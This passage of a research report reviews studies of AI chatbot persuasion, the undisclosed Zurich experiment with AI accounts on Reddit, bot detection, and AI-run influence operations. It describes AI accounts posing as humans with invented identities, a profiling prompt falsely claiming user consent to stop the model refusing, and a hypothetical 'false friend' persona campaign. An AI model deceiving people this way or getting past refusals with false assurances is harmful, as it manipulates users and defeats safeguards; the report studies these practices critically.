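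On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40, so each additional claim adds less. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders showed no clear difference in persuasiveness. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did.

Participants' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the slowed chatbots about 12 points lower, out of 100, for how strong their arguments were and how much participants learned from them. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much. Participants also found the slowed chatbots more humanlike.

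The explanation is weaker than the 89 percent suggests. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so something else about long, instant replies may also have mattered. The debaters' results also count against it. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The slowed chatbots made more than twice that many but were no more persuasive, so the debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps with better-chosen arguments.

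It also isn't clear why more claims would persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that the person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining it, which would help a dishonest operator. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up.

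### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and had 18 of its canvassers compete with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more.

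The chatbot was roughly three times as effective, although the margin of error for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Participants had only just received the money as a bonus, which makes it easier to part with than savings.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that whatever changes people's opinions most also gets the most action out of them. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Talking to the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

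The chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points, followed by asking people to plan when and how they would act, and then by building up from small commitments to larger ones.

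These correlations are less informative than they look because there were few versions to compare. In the second experiment, all eight strategies were also almost equally effective at getting signatures, which left little variation to correlate with. The finding that facts came last is somewhat more reliable.

Changes of opinion were concentrated among participants who hadn't already supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the evidence on turnout from messages between friends. Marta, too, already wants to save the hospital, so Dee doesn't have to change her mind about anything to get a donation to the legal fund, and has little need for 37 facts.

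### How much was left after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies. The table gives the effects for these people only.

| Persuader | Shift straight after (points) | Shift at follow-up (points) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
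| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The chatbots' remaining effect is small but probably real, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The humans' remaining effect is indistinguishable from zero, but that figure is too uncertain to show that chatbots change minds more durably, in the sense of keeping a larger share of their initial effect. The chatbots had more left because they started with a bigger effect. Their lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

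Earlier studies followed people for shorter periods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If people kept losing 60 percent of the remaining shift every month, almost none of it would be left after ten months. The new follow-up therefore suggests that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly, although the two studies used different models and issues.

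*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements was at least as large after two weeks as it was at first. Only about 50 people took part, and the later result was barely statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against the larger studies that found decay.

Whether this decay matters depends on what the operator wants. When the researchers offered participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. But the charity had already received the first donation. A fraudster needs the victim's trust only until the payment goes through, and a political operator can schedule the last conversation shortly before the election.

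The effect of repeated conversations matters to anyone who wants a lasting change of opinion, but the follow-up only measured what was left of single conversations on each policy. If each new conversation only restores what has faded, regular contact might hold someone near the 12.9-point shift for as long as it continues. If the effects add up, a chatbot that talks to someone every evening could move them much further than any of these experiments did. People might also get used to the arguments and stop responding to them.

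After each weekly chat that Carrillo and colleagues recorded, participants also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a related charity. Those answers may offer a hint, though there was no comparison group.

### What a disguise costs

The unrestricted chatbots shifted opinions by about 14 points. Slowing the chatbots to write like a human reduced that by about 4 points, or roughly 30 percent. A chatbot that poses as a retired school cook has to accept that loss, since nobody types 294 words in under a second. Dee would probably lose more, because the slowed chatbots argued for a policy throughout the conversation, while Dee spends most evenings talking about Marta's knee and the councillor.

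Even when slowed, the chatbots did as well as coached champions, and an operator can run thousands of them for far less than £30 an hour each. Dee could also spread the claims over several weeks, so that typing speed no longer limits the total. A friend who produced a dozen statistics every evening would be tiresome, but two or three a week might go unnoticed. Nobody has tested whether claims persuade as well when spread out like this.

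Posing as a human may not make a chatbot's arguments more convincing. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that American states charge residents. The chatbot told some participants it was a human and others it was an AI. Its persuasive effect did not measurably differ between the two groups, either straight after the conversation or five weeks later. This agrees with the result for the supposed human expert on conspiracy theories. An operator who wanted only to persuade someone in a single conversation would do better to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and let it write at full speed.

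The disguise might provide a relationship, but these experiments offer little evidence about its effect because the persuaders and their targets were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbots' lead may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts. Such trust could help Dee if Marta gives two facts from a friend more weight than thirty from a stranger. But Marta might become suspicious when a friend who has never wanted anything starts to campaign.

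### Getting people to talk

Other sceptics, like Ethan Porter, think that the difficulty of getting people to talk to chatbots will limit the bots' influence outside paid experiments. Ben Tappin, who worked on both the *Levers* study and the contest with the debaters, argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that differences in reach usually matter more than differences in persuasiveness. Popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even ten times as persuasive as an average one. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three other political scientists expect that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale.

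Chen and colleagues, most of them at Yale, measured how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to do so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisements to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, on the researchers' estimate, 57,000 extra supporters of a policy.

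Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading one person at between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advertisement. The comparison depends heavily on how much of the video's effect in an experiment they assume would survive in the real world. They asked 12 experts to estimate this and used the lowest answer, 1 percent, although the median was 14 percent. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. With the median answer, the video's cost falls to about $7 per person, making the chatbot several times more expensive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

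Their test is less relevant to chatphishing than to open campaigning. The advertisement invited people to chat with a machine, and most people would rather do something else. A false friend like Dee, who seems to share the target's cause and can talk about other things, may partly overcome this problem. But many of the people a bot approaches will never answer, and it has to keep the others interested for weeks. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but note that such long contact would also cost more.

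### A hypothetical calculation

Multiplying the number of people who talk to the chatbot by the share it persuades and the fraction of that change that lasts gives a rough estimate of a campaign's effect. The figures below combine results from different experiments with invented numbers, so they illustrate how the three factors interact but don't predict the effect of any real campaign.

Suppose an operator can approach a million people who might change their minds about a policy. In the first case, the operator uses advertisements, and 0.9 percent of people have one conversation with a chatbot. Support among them rises by 13 percentage points, as it did in the Yale experiment on college fees, and 14 percent of the change remains after ten months. The second case is the same except that the chatbot is twice as persuasive. In the third case, the chatbot poses as a friend in online groups and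 gets 5 percent of people to keep talking. Writing like a human makes it about 30 percent less persuasive, but regular contact preserves half of the change. The 5 percent and the preserved half are invented figures.

| Case | People who talk | Rise in support among them | Share that lasts | Extra supporters after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat through an advertisement | 9,000 | 13 points | 14% | About 160 |
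| The same, twice as persuasive | 9,000 | 26 points | 14% | About 330 |
| A false friend | 50,000 | 9 points | 50% | About 2,250 |

In this example, doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness adds fewer than 200 supporters, while the false friend wins about 14 times as many as the single chat despite being less persuasive. If only 1 percent of people kept talking, the false friend would win about 450 supporters, or about 130 if regular contact also didn't make opinion changes last longer. The case for worrying about false friends therefore depends mostly on how many people keep replying and whether repeated contact stops opinions from drifting back, neither of which the experiments with debaters and canvassers measured.

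## The undisclosed experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview

In nearly all the persuasion experiments described so far, people had agreed to take part, and many were paid. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users without their consent. They ran accounts that posed as human on r/changemyview, a forum with almost 4 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and the researchers told its moderators about the experiment only afterwards.

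The experiment tested the disguise that chatphishing often relies on, but hardly any of the trust-building. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of the accounts' comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. The archive holds 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions, so most posters probably heard from the software only once.

### How the accounts worked

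The team described its method in an anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without recent news, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the team used a version of GPT-4o it had trained further on comments that had succeeded on the forum.

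For every post, the software generated 16 replies and ran a knockout tournament with another model as the judge. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher read each comment first to check that it wasn't harmful.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the profiling model. The researchers told the model that the users had "provided informed consent" and that it needn't worry about ethics or privacy. No user had consented, and the researchers presumably included these assurances to keep the model from refusing.

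The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told members about the experiment on 26 April in a post, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025).

### What the researchers measured

A poster on r/changemyview who changes their mind, even partly, can award a "delta" (the symbol Δ) to the comment that persuaded them. The researchers measured the share of their own comments that earned one. For the human baseline, they took every direct reply to a post and counted it as a success if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath that reply.

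| Condition | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among expert members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 98th |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 96th |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 75th |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% | |

The experts were members who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment and had earned at least 30 deltas before that year. The researchers concluded that their own accounts were three to six times as persuasive as the human baseline.

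The experiment did not detect any advantage of personalised replies over generic ones. Personalisation also added little in the *Levers* experiments, where the chatbots likewise had only basic facts about each person.

### Whether the accounts outperformed people

The human baseline is low partly because it includes everyone who replied. A popular post attracts quick one-line replies and late replies, and the comparison sets all of these against the best of 16 AI drafts. This is a reasonable estimate of the threat, since an operator would also post only the best draft, but it isn't a fair test of a model against a person who is trying hard. The expert members are a better comparison, and the generic and personalised accounts still outperformed nearly all of them. Speed may have helped, since early comments are more likely to be read, though the researchers report that their results held when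 they accounted for it.

A bigger problem is that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. Posters who lose interest are probably more likely to delete a post and less likely to award a delta, so leaving out deleted posts could raise the success rate. The researchers don't explain in the draft whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline.

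If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 remaining comments earned about 70 deltas. Even if the other 583 comments had earned none, the overall rate would be nearly 7 percent, more than twice the baseline. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments across the whole experiment, or about 8 percent. That figure may be too low, because some of those comments came from accounts that Reddit had hidden from other users. So the accounts probably outperformed the average commenter, but the sixfold advantage is much less certain.

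Some of the other participants may also have been bots. Jaidka and Ahmed note that forum members asked how the researchers could know that the posters were people. A bot poster that awards deltas freely would raise everyone's rate, so it would distort the comparison only if it responded differently to AI-written text. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) points out that other commenters may have used AI. If they did, the human baseline includes some AI successes, and the true gap could be larger than the draft reports.

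The delta is a crude measure. In one of the draft's examples, a poster who wants higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects awards a delta for a comment that raised "factors that I previously ignored". The poster may have reversed their view or only qualified it slightly. Some people may also award deltas out of courtesy, because the forum's members pride themselves on being open-minded. Posters there are an unusually easy audience for an operator because they have announced that they are willing to be persuaded, unlike Marta, who never asked anyone to change her mind about the hospital.

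Nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a week later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of a single conversation had disappeared after five to ten months, and the effect of a single comment seems unlikely to last longer.

The draft is also unfinished. The researchers wrote it while the experiment was "still ongoing" and later agreed not to publish. Outsiders can read the comments, but Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell which condition each comment belonged to, so nobody can recalculate the rates in the table from the archive.

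### Posing as an insider

The community-aligned condition is the closest any of these experiments came to testing whether sounding like a member helps a chatbot persuade. Its model was trained on comments that members had rewarded, but it earned about half as many deltas as each of the other two versions. With roughly 160 comments in each condition, a difference that large would rarely occur by chance.

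This is weaker evidence against the idea of the fake insider than it looks. The community-aligned replies all came from one specially trained model, whereas the other conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The extra training may have taught the model to write like a forum member but weakened its arguments. r/changemyview is also an odd place to test belonging, because what its members share is a liking for argument. Members of Marta's campaign group share a side, so sounding like an outsider there would probably hurt Dee much more.

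The accounts also invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Another argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen the harm done by talk of "men vs women". Each identity suggested that the account was speaking from relevant experience, and readers on an anonymous forum had no way to check it.

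Such claims were common. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archive and found that 43 percent of the comments claimed an identity and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. They compared this with earlier studies of the forum, in which most human comments made no claim to authority. They also found disagreement in 93 percent of the AI comments, far more than in human comments, but the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post, which could explain much of the difference.

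Nobody knows whether the invented identities helped persuade anyone. The researchers didn't assign them at random, and Jaidka and Ahmed studied the wording of the comments rather than their success. Comparing the deltas for comments with and without a claimed identity would be a useful next step, though those comments would also differ in topic.

The disguise seems to have worked on readers. The draft reports that users never suggested that AI might have written the comments. Their silence is weaker evidence than it would be elsewhere, because members were apparently wary of making such accusations. When the moderators disclosed the experiment, they had to explain that members could discuss the fake accounts without breaking the forum's Rule 3.

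Reddit's own systems did better than its users at catching the bots. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers launched 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 stayed active. Reddit may have been reacting to how new accounts behaved rather than to AI-written text.

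### Whether the deception was justified

The researchers argued that people who know someone is trying to persuade them in a study may not behave as they would with a real manipulator, so "an unaware setting was necessary". They added that posters on this forum ask for counterarguments, and that their 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that gets about 7,000. The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings.

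The moderators replied that members come to the forum to talk to people. No member had agreed to let software profile them, and the fake rape survivor had passed the researchers' check for harmful content. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission, which had authorised arguments based on values.

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that that committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the team broke the forum's rules.

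The experiment also harmed the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, is quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) asking whether members would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Reading each comment in advance couldn't prevent this harm, because the discovery that the accounts were fake would have damaged trust even if every comment had been kind and accurate.

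Few critics thought the research question was unimportant. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that deception in research can be justified when the social value is high, but that respect for persons depends on informed consent. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who said the experiment left him feeling violated, thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

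The need for realism is a reasonable argument for not warning individual posters, but a much weaker one for not asking the moderators, who could have kept the experiment secret. The moderators have helped with many other studies. They say they would have refused this one, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask. The argument that the study's social value justified the deception also became weaker once the researchers agreed not to publish, because four months of deception had given the public only a preliminary draft.

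Researchers can get some of the evidence in other ways. The moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That avoids deceiving anyone, but people who posted years ago can't award deltas to the new replies. Researchers can also recruit volunteers who agree to take part without knowing what the study tests, as in the WhatsApp experiment.

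*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) shows that a field experiment can measure hidden persuasion without planting fake members in a community. Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the Yale study of chatbot advertisements, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

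Kalla's experiment is the strongest evidence so far against the fear that a chatbot can slowly change someone's politics without their noticing. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot outside a survey can't make its users sit through an argument. This may not fully apply to Dee. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, which may not happen often, whereas Dee met Marta in a group about the hospital and can mention it every evening. Dee also poses as a friend on the same side, which Kalla's experiment didn't test.

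### What changed afterwards

On 28 April 2025, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said that Reddit had banned every account involved and was preparing formal legal demands. By the next day, the university had announced a formal warning for the study's leader, and the researchers had decided not to publish. They later apologised and promised never to use the data again, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

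The ethics committee said it intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends independent studies of technology companies, condemned the experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025). It asked ethics boards and journals to be more vigilant, and asked regulators to require openness about experiments on the public, including those that companies run on their own users. It also worried that companies would use the scandal as an excuse to shut out legitimate researchers, as they had after earlier scandals.

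In early May 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would use outside services to verify that some users are human, as Gülen reported in *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify* (2025). Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit asks for proof only when it suspects an account. By July 2026, the company's AI tools were removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day and had cut users' exposure to spam by 20 percent, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). Those tools work best against accounts that act in bulk. An account that writes one thoughtful comment a day, as each of the 13 surviving Zurich accounts did on average, gives Reddit much less reason to ask for proof.

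## Bots and misinformation on social media

Most of the fake accounts that investigators have caught on social media posted publicly and made little attempt to befriend anyone. Some were social bots, which are run wholly or partly by software, while paid staff ran others by hand. In the best-measured campaign, millions of people could have seen the posts, but there is no sign that many changed their minds. Public debate still often treats the number of fake accounts or posts as a measure of their influence.

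### The Russian accounts of 2016

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people with posts from these accounts in their feeds changed their views or votes. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans several times between April 2016 and the election, then asked them how they had voted. The participants let the researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from everyone the participants followed and used Twitter's lists of the Russian accounts to identify their posts.

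The researchers estimate that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the campaign's posts in their feeds. But 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of all exposures, and 10 percent for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Much of the campaign, which favoured Donald Trump, therefore went to people who probably supported him already.

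Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. Their best estimate was that exposure moved the vote 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a margin of error from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

The study can't rule out every effect. The most exposed one percent of its 1,496 participants is only about 15 people, too few to show much about the effects of very heavy exposure. The researchers didn't assign posts at random, and they could see what was in a person's feed but not what the person read. They also studied only Twitter, and not the hacking and leaks of the same year. They suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in elections.

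The result also provides little evidence about accounts that pose as friends. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of exposures came from retweets by other accounts that participants followed, so most people had no relationship with the Russian personas whose posts they saw.

### How far bots spread false news

Two studies from 2018 seem to disagree about whether bots or people are to blame for false news. One of them, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral), traced about 126,000 chains of tweets and retweets that spread claims fact-checkers had examined. False claims travelled farther and faster than true ones, and users were 70 percent more likely to retweet them. The researchers used detection software to identify bots and compared the results with and without them. Bots sped up true and false claims about equally, so the researchers concluded that false news spreads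 farther because people are more likely to share it.

For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles on 120 websites with a record of publishing misinformation. In a sample of the accounts that had shared these links, bot-detection software classed only 6 percent as bots, but those accounts posted 31 percent of the tweets. Likely bots were most active in the first few seconds after an article appeared, and they often mentioned users with many followers, perhaps to get retweeted. People retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other people.

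Both conclusions could be right, because Vosoughi and colleagues were explaining why false news spreads more than true news. Bots that boost both equally don't widen that gap, but they still add to the total amount of false news. Shao and colleagues also counted every article from unreliable websites, though fact-checkers hadn't examined most of those articles. They included bots that reshared links first posted by humans, and they believe the other study missed this route.

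Neither study measured whether anyone came to believe the false news. A bot's post may have no human readers, and a person who shares it may have held the same view for years. Shao and colleagues calculated that disconnecting a small percentage of accounts, those most likely to be bots, would almost stop these links from spreading. But the calculation assumes that people who retweeted a link from a bot would not have found it elsewhere, and the most avid readers of these websites probably would have.

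### Why bot detectors make mistakes

Both studies identified bots mainly with a program called Botometer, although Vosoughi and colleagues got similar results with a second detector. Botometer was trained on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans. It calculates a score from 0 to 1 for each account from more than a thousand features, such as how often the account posts and whom it interacts with. Researchers then choose a threshold and count every account above it as a bot.

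*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) lists the results of tests on accounts already known to be bots or humans.

| Accounts tested | What they were | Share that Botometer got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the US Congress | People | 47% |
| Staff of the German news agency dpa | People | 35.9% |
| Reuters journalists | People | 17.7% |
| Nobel laureates | People | 12% |
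| Bots in the Botwiki collection | Bots | 60.7% |
| Bots listed by New Scientist | Bots | 36% |

A year after the April 2018 test on Congress, the error rate for the same group had dropped to 0.4 percent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added these politicians to the training data as examples of humans, which would have fixed the error only for this group.

Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false positives when bots are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 80 percent of the bots but wrongly flags 10 percent of the people. It flags 40 bots and 95 people, so about 70 percent of the flagged accounts belong to people.

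Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the bot detector Botometer on 4,134 accounts, of which 40 percent were bots. Botometer scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 means that a detector finds every bot and flags no humans. When they adjusted the share of bots to 15 percent, a common estimate for Twitter at the time, its score fell to 0.50. They also checked the accounts every day for three months, and some accounts' bot ratings varied enough to change whether they were classified as bots.

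Estimates of how common bots are can depend on the threshold for classifying an account as a bot. A German study reported that 9.9 percent of the Twitter followers of the country's main parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis 20 months later with the same threshold, the share was 51.8 percent. With the threshold that most other studies use, it was 67 percent. Choosing a sensible threshold requires knowing how common bots are, which is what the researchers are trying to find out.

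Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of flagged accounts by hand, including 109 from their German sample, and found no social bots. This is a good reason to distrust studies that reported large numbers of bots based on Botometer scores alone. It is weaker evidence that bots were absent, since a bot that wrote convincingly would have passed the inspection.

Language models make the text of posts less useful for identifying bots, but an account's history is harder to change. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports that, on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, account history detected bots about as well alone as in combination with the text. It still worked after the researchers rewrote the bots' tweets to resemble human ones. Bot operators can get around this by buying old accounts, which are sold on a grey market.

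The test may also have been too easy. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that many tests overstate how well detectors work because they compare bots with randomly chosen users. Very active genuine users would be harder to tell apart from bots, and detectors often fail on later data as personas change. Dee would be hard to detect because she posts no more than a talkative human and works mostly in private messages.

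### AI-run accounts that investigators have found

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes an early network of Twitter bots, which the researchers named fox8, that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts and replies. When ChatGPT refused an instruction, the software sometimes published the refusal, which exposed the network. The researchers found 1,205 such tweets, many containing a phrase such as "as an AI language model". About 81 percent seem to have come from requests for harmful or hateful content, though such requests are also the most likely to be refused. Many of the refusals appeared in replies, which suggests that the operator wanted the bots to converse, and the bots sometimes talked to each other. A more careful operator could have filtered out the refusals and might have avoided detection.

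In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced action against a Russian government network of 968 accounts on X, formerly Twitter. A deputy editor-in-chief at the Russian state broadcaster RT had led development of the network's software, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, ran an organisation that used it. One account posed as Ricardo Abbott of Minneapolis and posted a video of Vladimir Putin claiming that parts of Poland had been a gift from Russian forces. Another replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Putin justifying the war in Ukraine. X suspended the accounts.

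The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with other American, Canadian and Dutch agencies, explains how Meliorator worked. An operator chose a type of persona, and the program filled in a location, political views, a life story and an AI-generated photograph. It then liked, shared and commented on posts according to automated scenarios. Some accounts had full profiles and actively spread material. Others had almost empty profiles and mostly liked posts, while a third kind built up followers and repeated what the rest had posted.

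The software could answer direct messages but generally avoided it, because it would have had to reply in real time. Its developers apparently treated conversation as a burden, whereas a persona like Dee relies entirely on it. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department reports how many real people saw the posts or believed them.

Many of the later cases come from AI companies, which can see what operators ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that tried mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators controlled a supposed research body, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's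 *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents. Local employees wrote much of what the center published, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians.

The case resembles chatphishing in that these employees trusted a false identity over time. But the main documented use of AI was office work, and the people deceived were staff, not the public. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a scale of spread that runs to 6, and had never before disrupted one at that level. The operators said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but people reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, and even a widely repeated story may not change anyone's mind.

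The same report covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists and also posted comments in bulk. The operators had to win the trust of editors, which is far quicker than befriending readers one at a time because the articles then gain the credibility of the publications they appear in.

Two groups of accounts probably based in China came closer to befriending someone. They tried to influence American debates about AI, including with images about data centres, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that some of the accounts posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Befriending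 an influencer could be an efficient way to use fake accounts, because the influencer already has an audience.

Fake accounts can also be useful without persuading anyone. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese effort that used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person asked it to edit status reports on the wider effort.

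Other AI companies have published similar findings. Google reported in January 2025 that influence operators used its Gemini model for research, translation, and drafting messages and personas. Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries creating fake content with AI in July 2025 alone, though this count doesn't show how many people saw the content.

In April 2025, Anthropic described the closest known case to a network of persistent political personas. A commercial operator used Claude to run about 100 personas on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, though an interaction may mean no more than liking a post. None of their posts went viral, and the operator seems to have preferred steady engagement to sudden popularity, as someone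 planning to build trust would.

No public report appears to document an AI persona that befriended people in a real community for months and then used their trust for a political cause. The Zurich accounts remained on Reddit for four months, but most posters probably met them only once. Such personas may exist undetected, because an AI company usually sees the operator's requests but not the resulting friendship, and sees neither if the operator runs an open-source model. The platform sees the messages but not the software that produced them.

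Money may also explain the absence of political chatphishing. A fraudster who spends weeks befriending someone can take their savings, but a political operator who does the same gains one vote at most. Even with cheap software, the operator may get more for their money by posting to a crowd or fooling an editor.

### The warning about AI swarms

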